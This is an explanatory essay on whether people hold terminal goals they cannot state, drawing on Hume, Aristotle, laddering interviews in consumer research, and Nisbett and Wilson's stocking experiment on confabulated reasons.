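# Do People Have Terminal Goals They Cannot State? Inferring Final Ends from Reasons and Behaviour

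## What a terminal goal is, and the ways a person can fail to state one

A terminal goal, which philosophers also call a final end or ultimate desire, is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something a person wants because they believe it will lead to something else they want. Suppose a woman puts on her coat at work and a colleague asks why. She says she is going to the espresso bar on Main Street because its espresso is the best in town. When the colleague asks why she wants an espresso, she says she likes the taste. If the colleague then asks why she wants to taste something she likes, she will probably have nothing to add. Going to Main Street is an instrumental goal, and she would drop it if the office kitchen had equally good coffee. As far as her answers show, the taste is a terminal goal.

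Her answers form a chain of reasons that ends when she can give no further reason. Someone else in the queue may drink espresso only to stay awake through a meeting, so the act alone does not show where a chain ends.

The answers don't settle it either. A stated reason is what a person says when someone asks why they did, chose or want something. The operating reason is the one that actually moved them, whether or not they report it. Perhaps the woman walks to Main Street because a friend works behind the counter, and the taste has little to do with it. She may know this and prefer not to say so, or she may never have noticed. If she wants the friend's company for its own sake, that company is an unstated end, meaning a terminal goal that a person has but does not, or cannot, put into words. Philosophers have long argued over whether people have such ends and how anyone could discover them,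 and psychologists have run experiments that bear on both questions.

### Ultimate desires as causes

Philosophers usually distinguish instrumental from ultimate desires by how they are caused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes practical reasoning as a process in which a desire and a belief together produce or sustain another desire. For example, a person who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. That desire combines with another belief, such as that the way there is on foot, to produce a third desire, and so on until the person wants to do something simple enough to do directly, such as standing up. A desire is instrumental if practical reasoning produces or sustains it, and ultimate otherwise. On this account, there must be some ultimate desires, or the chain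 would run in a circle or go on for ever. An ultimate desire motivates an action when it is part of the reasoning that leads to the action.

Under this definition, a person need not be aware that a desire is ultimate. A desire is ultimate because of its place among the causes of other desires, and a person could be wrong about that place much as they could be wrong about what gave them a headache. So the causal account permits unstated ends, but it does not show that there are any.

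It also allows an ultimate desire to be for almost anything. Much of the literature concerns whether people ever want another person's good as an end or only their own, but Bishop Joseph Butler pointed out in 1726 that revenge fits neither description. Someone bent on revenge wants another person to suffer, which doesn't benefit the victim and need not benefit the avenger. The encyclopedia adds the desires for great works of art to survive, for space exploration to continue, and to do one's duty. An observer with a short list of candidates (pleasure, money, status) will therefore tend to find one of them at the end of every chain.

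Psychologists who study motives make nearly the same distinction. In *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002) use "ultimate" for whatever state a person is seeking at a given time, not for something cosmic or most important, and a person can have several ultimate goals at once. For example, when a town plans bicycle paths, a resident who wants paths to ride on has the paths as an ultimate goal. A business executive who supports the same plan for the sake of a better public image will probably lose interest when a cheaper way to get one turns up. They also distinguish goals from unintended consequences, which people easily mistake for goals. A company that moves its factory to a poor district for the cheap labour may bring jobs to people who had none, though providing those jobs was neither its end nor its means.

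*Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, a page on the reference site Arbital, adds that the value of an instrumental goal depends on what comes after it, so adding the value of a car ride to the value of arriving counts the same good twice. A terminal goal, such as enjoying a piece of chocolate, keeps its value whatever happens later.

### Intrinsic value and "terminal values"

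People use the phrase "for its own sake" both to describe a person's terminal goals, which is a matter of psychology, and to say that something has intrinsic value, which is a matter of what is good. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often conflate the distinction between ends and means, which concerns how people value things, with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, which concerns whether a thing's value comes from itself or from another source.

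Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the separation but amends it, and gives cases in which a thing's value does not match how people value it. A child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, though the bear has no value. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anybody knew of it. Langton also describes an attitude that the contrast between ends and means leaves out. Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage, so he values it neither for its own sake nor for its effects. Valuing something "for the sake of something else" therefore includes more than valuing it as a means. An instrumental goal is the narrower case, in which a person wants something for what they believe it will bring about.

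The confusion between wanting and being good matters in practice because a chain of reasons can answer either of two questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) works through a chain of answers to "why is that good?". Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, which is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure, and the speaker finally says that pleasure just is good. The woman with the coat was answering "why do you want that?". People switch from one question to the other without noticing. Batson and colleagues describe a student who volunteers at a nursing home to put community service on her résumé. If a visitor asks why she volunteers and she replies that old people need company, she has given a good reason for volunteering, but not the reason she does it.

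The word "terminal" is a second source of trouble. In social psychology it recalls the survey that Milton Rokeach published in 1973, which asks people to rank 36 values in two lists of 18. *Values Theory and Research* describes the "instrumental values" as modes of conduct, such as politeness, honesty and obedience, and the "terminal values" as desired end states, such as freedom, equality, peace and salvation. The lists sort values by kind and do not record what role a value plays in a person's reasoning. Batson and colleagues caution against confusing the two, because one person may want a world at peace as an end and another may want it for the sake of personal safety, yet both may rank it first. A person can also want honesty for its own sake, although Rokeach classed it as an instrumental value.

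The psychologist Shalom Schwartz kept the two formats in a later survey of 56 values, described in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994). The first 30 items are nouns, in the style of terminal values, and the other 26 are adjectives. Respondents rate each as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 for supreme importance down to −1 for something opposed to their values. Schwartz had answers from 25,863 people in 44 countries. They are a great deal of evidence about what people will endorse from a printed list, but poor evidence about unstated ends, because Schwartz takes values to be conscious goals and the list supplies the words for them.

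### Evolutionary function and personal goals

The third thing people mistake for a terminal goal is a behaviour's evolutionary function, meaning the effect by which it helped ancestors survive and reproduce. Here too the vocabulary is misleading, because "ultimate" describes a person's final end in one literature and an explanation by evolutionary function in another. Biologists commonly contrast these "ultimate" explanations with "proximate" ones, which describe what goes on inside the animal.

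Buller (1999), in *DeFreuding Evolutionary Psychology*, argues that the phrase "in order to" leads people to confuse motives with evolutionary functions. If a man goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream, then, roughly, a representation of getting the ice cream was among the causes of his going. If a male lion kills cubs in order to bring their mother into oestrus, then killing cubs had this effect among ancestral lions, and lions that did it left more offspring because of the effect. The lion need not have oestrus in mind. Because the same phrase is used for both, it is easy to arrange motives and functions in a single hierarchy with reproduction at the top. Nobody is aware of pursuing reproduction in most of what they do, so it starts to look like an unconscious goal. *Human motivation is organized hierarchically, from proximal (means) to ultimate (ends)* (2025), a commentary in *Behavioral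 and Brain Sciences*, still uses such a hierarchy and proposes evolutionary science as a way to unravel the motivations behind actions that seem disconnected from adaptive goals.

Buller's main evidence against unconscious reproductive goals is that people are so bad at reaching them. The psychologist David Buss had asked why men do not line up at sperm banks if they want as many descendants as possible. Buller adds that if the wish were unconscious, couples should forget or misuse their contraceptives far more often than they do. It is simpler to suppose that people want sex, love and their children's welfare as ends, and that wanting these things had reproductive consequences. This argument is strong against a powerful general wish for offspring, but weaker against a faint wish that other wishes usually outweigh.

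Few of Buller's targets would defend inferring people's motives from evolutionary functions. In *Response to Buller*, Hagen agrees that the inference is a mistake but denies that most evolutionary psychologists make it. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson had written in 1988 that evolutionary psychology "is not a theory of motivation". Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on altruism, point out that natural selection might well give parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Such parents would raise their own fitness by helping their children, but they would be helping for the children's sake.

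A claim about function can pass for a claim about a person's goal, as it does in *The Elephant in the Brain* (Simler and Hanson, 2017). Simler and Hanson argue that "hidden motives" lie behind much of everyday life, including education, charity and medicine. They write that people who introspect about medicine find only the wish for health, but that reverse-engineering their motives from behaviour gives a more interesting picture. In *Hidden Motives*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Robin Hanson, an economist, argues that medicine does less for health than people suppose and is mostly a way to show each other that they care by spending money.

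This sounds like a claim about what a patient's family wants. Artir Kel, who reviewed the book on the website Nintil, accepted most of its observations but objected to the word "motive", arguing that an evolutionary explanation does not justify claims about what motivates an individual. Hanson replied in *A LONG review of Elephant in the Brain*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the book is about purposes that people's behaviour achieves better than it achieves the purposes they cite, and that "we call these purposes 'motives'". He said the book deals with the distal, or remote, causes that shaped the behaviour, and does not try to determine how far people are lying rather than unaware. Read this way, the claim about medicine explains why a practice exists and leaves open what any patient or relative wants. Yet almost nine years after publication, in *what hidden motives imply*, also on Overcoming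 Bias, Hanson restated the thesis as the claim that people are quite often wrong about their own motives. The evidence about function does not establish this claim about individuals.

The philosopher Agnes Callard pressed Hanson on this gap in the podcast. Callard said that a person learns nothing about sexual desire from being told that it evolved for the sake of children, because what they are after is so different from what the evolutionary story puts in its place. Hanson answered that the distal story can change how people feel, at least by degrees. Hanson reported worrying less about whether the appointment is today or tomorrow, and attending more to reassuring the sick person, as a result of knowing what medicine is really for. The two cases may well differ, because the wish to show care is familiar and could be part of a relative's practical reasoning alongside the wish for a cure.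 To show that it is, one would need evidence that this wish, together with a belief about how to show care, brings about the trip to the doctor, and not just evidence that such trips display care.

### Five ways of failing to state an end

Only wants that belong to the person can be terminal goals in the sense of the causal account, which excludes much of what goes on unnoticed in a mind. Buller contrasts Pat, who is jealous of Kim's flirtation with Leslie and does not know it, with the processes that estimate depth from the images on the two retinas. Pat's jealousy belongs to the person, as the sort of state that people ascribe to one another and sometimes admit to, while the depth calculation belongs to a mechanism inside the person. Hagen draws the same line for sexual attraction. People detect bodily symmetry without knowing that they do, but what they want is an attractive partner.

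Even among these, a person may fail to state an end for quite different reasons.

- Nobody has ever asked. A commuter takes the river road every morning for the view, has never had occasion to say so, and would say so at once.
- The person lacks the words. Someone in love, in a community with no term for romantic love, may be able to do little more than point at the beloved.
- The person is unwilling to admit it. The student at the nursing home knows that she is there for her résumé and tells the staff that she loves old people.
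- The person is sincerely mistaken. A father believes that he runs a baseball team for his daughter's sake, when what he wants is to be back in the game himself.
- There is no determinate end to state. A man says that he wants a change, and nothing in his mind settles whether a new job or a new town would be the thing he wanted.

Only some of these people have a goal they do not know about. The commuter would recognise his after a moment's reflection, and the student already knows hers. The man who wants a change has no hidden goal to discover, so an investigator who supplied one would be inventing it. The father is the clear case of someone who has an end without knowing it. Simler and Hanson give a reason to expect many like him: people gain socially by appearing less selfish than they are, and they can keep up the appearance better when they know less about their own motives. The same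 incentive would produce people like the student, who know their goals and keep quiet about them.

A person who lacks the words for a terminal goal is harder to classify. Hagen imagines a researcher born in a society with only two colour terms, black and white. Everyone there describes what they see in those terms, but experiments show that they can readily tell red from green and blue. People can have experiences they lack words for, and Hagen suggests that the same is true of feelings such as romantic love. The comparison is weaker for terminal goals. An experimenter can test colour perception by asking people to sort coloured chips, but a want that nobody can name has to be inferred from what the person pursues, and several different wants can lead to the same pursuit.

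These failures can look alike to an onlooker, since each may produce silence or a reason that does not fit the person's behaviour, but they need different remedies. Asking is enough for the commuter, and a promise of confidentiality might be enough for the student, but candour will not help the father, because his honest answer is wrong. The nine cases that follow each test one or more of these five possibilities, beginning with a man who answers every question about why he exercises until he has no answer left.

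## The man who exercises: following reasons until they stop

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Hume calls the avoidance of pain an ultimate end, or terminal goal.

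Hume then gives the man a different set of answers. He may want health because he needs it for his work, work because he wants money, and money because it is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume thought it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. He says the man may "also" give these answers, so the two sets are compatible, and one habit can belong to two chains of reasons that stop in different places. A questioner who stopped after the first chain would not learn that the man also wanted pleasure.

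Hume argued that morality rests on sentiment. Reason can tell people which actions lead to which results, but if they don't care about a result, they won't care about the means of getting it either. So a chain of reasons has to end in something that people like or dislike without reasoning their way to it. This is what he meant by saying that reason can never account for ultimate ends.

At its most modest, the claim means that a man who reaches an ultimate end has no further end to cite. In *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, Piper (1988) argues that Hume also held the stronger view that reason cannot criticise ultimate ends. One of Piper's examples, borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, is a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. Another is the billionaire Howard Hughes, who spent his last years drugged in a dark, sealed room watching old films. Most people would call these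 ends irrational. According to Piper, Hume had no grounds for doing so, although many scholars have tried to find some for him.

Neither version implies that the man doesn't know his ultimate end. He readily names pain, but has no reason for hating it. His end would be unstated only if he were wrong or silent about where his chain of reasons stops. For example, he might exercise because he is vain about his figure, but find it easier to talk about sickness. Hume accepts the man's answers without considering this possibility.

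Even an honest answer can be ambiguous at the last step. Hume also says that virtue is desirable on its own account, for the immediate satisfaction it gives. This could mean that people want virtue as a way of getting the satisfaction, or that finding virtue satisfying is just what it is like to want it for its own sake. A man who ends his chain of reasons with "I enjoy it" might mean either.

### Why chains have to stop

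Hume's ground for thinking that every chain stops is that there cannot be a "progress *in infinitum*", with one thing always the reason for wanting another. Set out in full, the argument needs more than this:

1. A man wants something, such as exercise.
2. If he wants everything only for the sake of something else, his chain of reasons either goes on for ever or returns to something already in it.
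3. The chain cannot go on for ever.
4. The chain cannot return to something already in it.
5. So there is at least one thing that he does not want only for the sake of something else.

The ban on infinite chains is easy to accept if each link consists of a desire and a belief in someone's head, as on the causal account of ultimate desires, because nobody can have infinitely many of them. The ban on circles, which Hume does not mention, is harder to justify. Suppose the man wants health so that he can work, wants work for the money, and wants the money to pay for the doctor and the gym that keep him healthy. Each answer could be true, and he would never run out of them.

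Vranas (2005) reports in *Aristotle on the Best Good* that Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe object that a person in such a circle could get everything he desires and still gain nothing he really wants, because he wants none of it for its own sake. This objection makes the circle sound bleak but doesn't show that it is impossible. The causal account supplies a better one. If each desire arises only from another in the circle, none could have come first. But this rules out only a circle in which no desire had a cause outside the circle. Once the man has all three desires, each might help sustain the others.

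People can also want something both for its own sake and for the sake of something else. Vranas takes an example from the Aristotle scholar C. D. C. Reeve, of someone who plays the cello for its own sake and also to contribute to a string quartet. The conclusion of the regress argument still holds, because the cellist does not want to play only for the sake of something else. But the example shows a problem with trying to find ends by asking "why?". If the cellist answers that the quartet needs her, she has not denied that she would play alone, so a further reason does not show that the previous answer was merely a means.

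### From many stopping points to one

The regress argument is much older than Hume. Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that every art, inquiry, action and choice seems to aim at some good. Some of these serve others, as bridle-making serves riding and riding serves the general's art of war. In the second chapter he supposes that there is an end we want for itself, and for the sake of which we want everything else. He adds that we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, since choice would then go on without limit and leave desire "empty and futile". He concludes that this end will be the best good.

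Many readers have accused Aristotle of a simple mistake. Even if every chain of reasons ends somewhere, the chains need not all end in the same place. Reeve, in notes to a translation of the *Ethics*, compares the inference to concluding that all boys love the same girl because each boy loves some girl. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, a conference paper that defends Aristotle, mentions another comparison, to concluding that all roads end in one place because each ends somewhere. Hume's man has two chains, one ending in freedom from pain and the other in pleasure, and the regress argument does not require them to end in the same place. Green, in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, explains that critics disagree about where the alleged mistake occurs, with some finding it in the opening lines and others in the second chapter.

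Vranas offers a reading on which Aristotle does not make this mistake. Let P(x, y) mean that people pursue x because of y. An end u is universal if people pursue every end because of it, so that P(y, u) holds for every end y, including u itself. An end n is non-instrumental if people pursue it because of nothing else, so that P(n, y) fails for every y other than n. Neither property guarantees the other. If there were two universal ends, people would pursue each because of the other, so neither would be non-instrumental. Likewise, if there were two non-instrumental ends, neither would be universal.

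Suppose, as Vranas thinks Aristotle does, that there is at least one universal end and at least one non-instrumental end. Call the universal end u. People pursue every other end because of u, so only u can be non-instrumental. Since something is non-instrumental, it must be u. There cannot be a second universal end, because people would then pursue u because of that end, and u would be instrumental. So exactly one end is both universal and non-instrumental, and it has a fair claim to be called the best good.

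This proof is valid, but it assumes that a universal end exists, so it cannot establish one. Vranas also finds a subtler mistake in the rest of the argument. Aristotle argues that some end is non-instrumental by ruling out infinite chains, but a chain can also be circular. A man who works to stay healthy, and stays healthy in order to work, has a chain that never stops even though it contains only a few things.

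Aristotle held that people choose honour, pleasure and understanding both for their own sake and for the sake of happiness. If that were true of everyone, Hume's man would have happiness as an end even though his stated reasons stopped at avoiding pain, and a questioner could add happiness to them. The regress argument alone doesn't justify adding it, because it shows only that the man has at least one ultimate end and doesn't establish how many he has.

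Thomas Aquinas, who followed Aristotle in the thirteenth century, did believe that each person acts for a single last end, and he had to explain why people so rarely think about it. He answered in the *Summa Theologiae* that a traveller need not think of the destination at every step, because the original intention still directs everything done on the way. This is a good reply to anyone who supposes that an end must be in mind whenever it guides what someone does. But Aquinas's traveller, like the commuter on the river road, once decided where to go and could name the place if asked. The comparison does not help with a person who never formed the intention and could not name the destination.

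Elizabeth Anscombe, one of the philosophers who accused Aristotle of the mistake about chains, gave her own account of where chains of reasons stop in *Intention* (1957). She imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he says he just wants it. Anscombe thought that the listener would not yet understand him and would keep looking for what was desirable about the mud. The questions properly end only when he describes the mud in a way that shows what he sees in it, for example that it is pleasant to hold.

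Hume's man passes this test, since "sickness is painful" is such a description. The man who counts blades of grass may not. For Hume, a bare liking for counting could be a final end, but Anscombe would want the man to say what he likes about it, for example that it is soothing or a kind of game. If she is right, someone who runs out of answers before saying what is good about the thing he wants has not reached an end.

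### Turning the conversation into a method

Psychologists and market researchers have turned Hume's conversation into a standard procedure called laddering. *Laddering*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, traces it to a 1965 dissertation by Dennis Hinkle, who wanted to find the more abstract ideas behind people's everyday distinctions. In 1982, Jonathan Gutman applied a similar approach to shopping. According to his "means-end" theory, people choose a product's features for their consequences, and care about those consequences because of their values. Reynolds and Gutman (1988) then wrote a detailed manual, *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*.

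The interview usually takes 60 to 75 minutes. The interviewer first asks the respondent to draw a distinction, often by presenting three brands and asking how two of them are alike and different from the third. The respondent describes both sides of the difference and says which side is preferable. The interviewer then asks "Why is that important to you?" about each answer in turn. In a study of salty snacks, for example, one woman picked out flavoured chips, which have a strong taste. The strong taste made her eat less, eating less kept her from getting fat, and not getting fat gave her a better figure, which mattered for her self-esteem.

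Researchers then sort the answers into three levels: attributes of the product (the flavouring and the strong taste), consequences (eating less, not getting fat and having a better figure) and values (self-esteem). They also merge similar answers under a shared code, so that "not too drunk", "not too tired" and "don't say dumb things" all count as avoiding the negative effects of alcohol. Without this, few people's ladders would match, but broad codes lose what each person meant.

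Researchers then make a square table called an implication matrix, with every code listed along both the side and the top. Each cell records how many times the row's code led to the column's code, either directly or with other answers in between. With 50 or 60 respondents, researchers typically ignore any link that occurs fewer than three to five times. They draw the remaining links as a diagram, with attributes at the bottom and values at the top.

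Reynolds and Gutman illustrate this with made-up ladders from 67 drinkers of wine coolers, a sweet mixture of wine and fruit juice. Ten of the ladders lead directly from carbonation to refreshment, 10 from refreshment to quenching thirst, 14 from quenching thirst to a feeling of reward, 11 from reward to impressing others, and 9 from impressing others to self-esteem. A cutoff of four keeps all these links, so the diagram shows an unbroken path from carbonation to self-esteem. Only two of the 67 ladders contain both refreshment and self-esteem. The other ladders behind the path come from people who began with another attribute, skipped a step or finished with a different value.

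Reynolds and Gutman acknowledge that a chain can appear in the diagram even if no individual gave it. This does no harm if the aim is to design an advertisement. But a diagram built from many people's answers is poor evidence about the ends of any one of them, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that a particular drinker buys wine coolers for her self-esteem.

### Fifty-one students on losing weight

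A study with real respondents comes closer to Hume's case. Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen (1995), in *A means-end chain approach to consumer goal structures*, asked 51 marketing students at an American university why they wanted to lose weight. The students filled in a printed form instead of talking to an interviewer. They could give up to four reasons, each in the first of a row of three boxes, and in each following box they explained why the previous answer mattered. Three judges sorted the 342 goals they mentioned, about seven per student, into 12 categories.

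Pieters and colleagues then scored how far each goal served as an end by dividing the number of times another goal led directly to it by its total number of direct links in either direction. The scores could range from 0, for a goal that served only as a means, to 1, for a goal that never led to another. Health scored 0.16, so the students, like Hume's man, mostly wanted it for the sake of something else. Happiness scored 0.89 and a long life 0.88. Although Aristotle put happiness at the top, about one in nine of its links led to another goal.

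Self-esteem scored in the middle, at 0.53. The students mentioned it more than any other goal, but it led to a further goal almost as often as another goal led to it. In the wine-cooler example, self-esteem is a value by definition, so it belongs at the top of a ladder. The students' answers suggest that some people stop at self-esteem while others go on to name a further goal.

With a cutoff of four, Pieters and colleagues could represent 72 per cent of all the direct links with only 17 of the 132 possible connections between different goals. They also found that the links ran mainly in one direction. Their test statistic implies that about 158 links ran from a lower-scoring goal to a higher-scoring one, and about 34 ran the other way. Some of this imbalance is inevitable, because the scores come from the same links, but it is large enough to suggest that the students broadly agreed on which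 goals were for the sake of which others.

The study cannot show whether people's reasons form loops. The researchers deleted the repetition when a student returned to their first goal after one other goal, and a row of three boxes has no space for a longer loop. If a student filled all three boxes, the chain ended because the form had no more space.

Pieters and colleagues did not check beforehand whether the students wanted to lose weight, because they hoped to compare people who cared about the subject with people who did not. Yet every student listed at least two goals, so any who did not want to lose weight still gave reasons for wanting to. Their answers may describe why a person might want to lose weight, which is much easier to work out than one's own motives.

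### Answers that the interviewer helps to produce

Reynolds and Gutman give sample conversations that show how an interviewer should keep going when the respondent gets stuck in a face-to-face interview. One man prefers a wine cooler after work because of its full-bodied taste. Asked why a satisfying drink is important, he replies, "Because it is. I just enjoy it." Hume would have stopped here, but the interviewer asks what he would drink if there were no wine coolers. He says light beer, but he finds it hard to stop drinking beer and then falls asleep before he can talk to his wife. These talks matter for their relationship, and the researchers record good family life as the value at the top of his ladder.

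The interviewer changed the question, so the man's answers explain different things. "I just enjoy it" explains why he has a drink after work, and his answers about his wife explain why he chooses a wine cooler over a beer. He may want the taste for its own sake and also want to stay awake, much as the cellist wants both to play and to help the quartet. The interview therefore doesn't show that family life was what he wanted all along. Recording a single chain with family life at the top would make his enjoyment a means, although he never said that he enjoyed the drink for his family's sake.

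Other techniques seem to help people remember. Someone who likes having less alcohol at parties says "I don't know" when the interviewer asks why, but after thinking back to last weekend's party, explains that getting drunk might mean not being invited again. Someone else buys small bottles "out of habit", but when the interviewer asks about large ones, explains that the drink would get warm and go to waste. These answers are specific and easy to believe, which suggests that people often say "I don't know" at first only because nobody has asked them before.

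The evidence is weaker when the interviewer asks about other people. One respondent drinks wine coolers at a friend's house "just because they have them". Asked why the friends serve them, the respondent guesses that they want to impress their guests, probably because of their self-esteem. Self-esteem then goes at the top of the ladder. The technique assumes that people reveal their own private motives when they talk about others. This respondent may have done so, but may equally have been describing the friends.

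Reynolds and Gutman also suggest staying silent until the respondent thinks of something, or revealing a personal fact, "typically fabricated", so that the respondent feels less inhibited. They call the second option the most dangerous. Laddering is attractive because it can get past "I don't know", but an interviewer who gets more answers in these ways cannot tell which ones describe reasons the person had before the interview. This makes the upper rungs hard to trust. Grunert and Grunert warned in 1995 that repeated questions can push people into inventing higher rungs.

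Asking people for their reasons on a printed form, called "hard" laddering, removes the pressure from an interviewer, but it also removes the chance to clear up misunderstandings that a free conversation, or "soft" laddering, allows. Studies using the two methods disagree about whether people's answers really form a hierarchy. Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, ask whether this is because some of the printed forms break the assumptions of the original method. Even if it is, following those assumptions would not show that a person's last answer was the end that moved them.

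Laddering can also miss ends that people have. Kilwinger and van Dam (2021), in *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*, used it with 31 banana farmers in Uganda and concluded that something a respondent never mentions may still be important to them. They imagine two groups of farmers who both say that using less pesticide saves money, but only the first group adds that it is better for their health. The second group may care less about health. But the difference may have nothing to do with their ends. They may not know that pesticides can harm their health, or they may be organic farmers, who don't think about the amount of pesticide at all.

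### What it means when the answers run out

Laddering needs a rule for when to stop. *AWOSE*, a paper on building ethical analysis into systems engineering, quotes one from the design researcher Gilbert Cockton, in which the interviewer continues until the consumer "can only say that something really matters to them". Much the same happens to Hume's man when he reaches pain. But the rule depends on what a person is able to say, and people run out of things to say for several reasons.

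Sometimes reasons stop because they have reached a terminal goal. This is the natural reading of the man who hates pain, because he can say exactly what he dislikes and further questions don't change his answer. The reading would be more convincing if his reasons for his diet or his choice of job also ended at his hatred of pain. This agreement would not be conclusive, since a person can have one favourite explanation for everything, but it would provide a check that a single chain of reasons cannot.

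Sometimes people have a reason but lack the words for it. The respondent at the party had a reason and needed a concrete memory to find it. If someone gives a detailed answer when asked about a particular occasion, their earlier silence probably didn't mean they had run out of reasons. If they still cannot answer, they may have a reason too vague to put into words, or they may have no further reason, and an observer cannot tell which.

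Chains can also end because of tiredness or the design of the interview. After an hour of "why is that important to you?", a person may say "it just is" to end the interview. Because time is limited, Reynolds and Gutman advise interviewers to leave a stalled ladder and return to it later if they can. About a quarter of respondents produce no more than one ladder, which may have more to do with their patience or their interest in the product than with how many ends they have. A second interview on another day would distinguish some of these cases, since a person who was tired may give further reasons and a person who had reached an end should not.

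Finally, people stop giving reasons where it is socially comfortable to stop. Few listeners will question an answer like family, health or self-respect. If the interviewer had asked the man with the wine coolers why he values his family life, he might have mentioned love, loneliness or a fear of divorce. The interviewer did not ask, because family life was already on the list of values. Reynolds and Gutman recognise that people give superficial answers on sensitive subjects to avoid looking into their real reasons. A respectable last answer therefore deserves particular caution, although plenty of people do want their families to be happy and have nothing to hide.

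Better interviewing can reduce these uncertainties, but it relies on people being able to report what motivated them. Reynolds and Gutman themselves note that consumers are not particularly good at recognising what best explains their preferences between brands. A person might answer every question sincerely and arrive at a plausible end, yet be wrong from the first answer onwards.

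## Four identical pairs of stockings: whether stated reasons were the real ones

An experimenter can check the first answer in a chain of reasons by offering people a choice between identical things. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report doing this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. They tried and failed to influence people through the smell of the garments, but passers-by chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

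The natural reasons to give for liking stockings are their knit, sheerness or weave, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no. Many gave the interviewer a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or were talking to a madman.

Psychologists say that a person confabulates when they sincerely give a reason that was not their real one. The stockings became a standard example, and many psychologists and philosophers have taken them to show that people do not know why they do things.

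### Plausible theories

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own choices the way they would explain a stranger's. Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, found a plausible answer, and at most checked that the people he most disliked were absent, rather than looking back at what caused his enjoyment. Such theories come from culture or experience and are often right, so people who rely on them are often right too. But no common theory links the quality of stockings to their position on a table, so position never comes to mind as a reason.

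If this is correct, an outsider with the same theories should explain people's judgments as well as those people can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

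For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports matched the real effects of the details almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match). The outsiders' guesses matched them just as well, at 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the readers' reports had a correlation of −0.31 with the real effects, and the outsiders were about as far off. Each correlation covers only five details, so the exact figures mean little. The correlations also compare averages, which could hide individual readers who knew what had swayed them.

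Nisbett and Wilson argued from this result that a correct explanation shows that a person is aware of what influenced them only if it is more accurate than one an outsider would give from a general description of the situation.

The experimenters were no better than their subjects at judging what had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson had picked situations in which they expected the subjects to be wrong and themselves to be right. But most of the things they thought would influence people had no effect, and many that they thought would have no effect did. They discovered this only by comparing groups. In one study, for example, some students read a harrowing scene from a novel that included a passage about a baby's messy crib, and others read the scene without that passage. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who read it said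 that it had increased the impact.

This is a warning to anyone who infers hidden ends from behaviour. When a family says they want a cure and an observer decides they really want to show they care, the observer may also be applying a plausible theory.

### Causes that are not reasons

Position can affect a choice without being anyone's reason for it. Newell and Shanks (2014) make this objection in *Unconscious influences on decision making* and credit it to a 1978 reply by Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller. The passers-by usually looked at the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. Suppose a woman compares each pair with the one before and prefers the newer pair unless it is worse. Since the pairs are identical, her preference moves from each pair to the next, and she ends up with the one on the far right, although she has considered only quality. Newell and Shanks compare her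 to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

Nobody knows how many of the passers-by chose this way, because the interviewers did not ask. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar guess, that shoppers habitually hold off on what they see first. Anyone using the rule would have chosen the last pair, and not everyone did, so at most some of them used it. Even for those who did, "it's the best quality" leaves out that they judged every pair equally good and chose by a preference for the newer one.

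*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking case, argues that sceptics should test whether introspection reveals a decision process, not whether it reveals the psychological causes of that process. By this standard, a woman who noticed herself comparing the pairs would have introspected successfully, even if she had no idea what made her favour the newer one. The article also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and retrospection. The passers-by explained their choices afterwards, so any mistakes could have come from memory or guesswork.

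Whichever side is right about introspection, the study provides little evidence about people's ends. The passers-by presumably wanted to find the best pair, or to help with a survey. A woman could be mistaken about why the fourth pair seemed best and still correctly report that she wanted the best pair.

Some of the other research that Nisbett and Wilson review is more closely related to what people want. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more witnesses. Their subjects denied that the other people had affected them, however tactfully or bluntly the researchers asked. But witnesses might change a person's beliefs without changing their ends. Someone who wants the victim to get help may do nothing because they assume that another witness has already gone for a doctor.

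In another experiment, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides of snakes while hearing a steady heartbeat that they believed was their own. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds without taking them for heartbeats. Yet their answers to questions about how much they feared snakes showed no drop in fear. This suggests that a motive, in this case fear, can weaken without the person reporting the change, although the participants all knew they had the motive.

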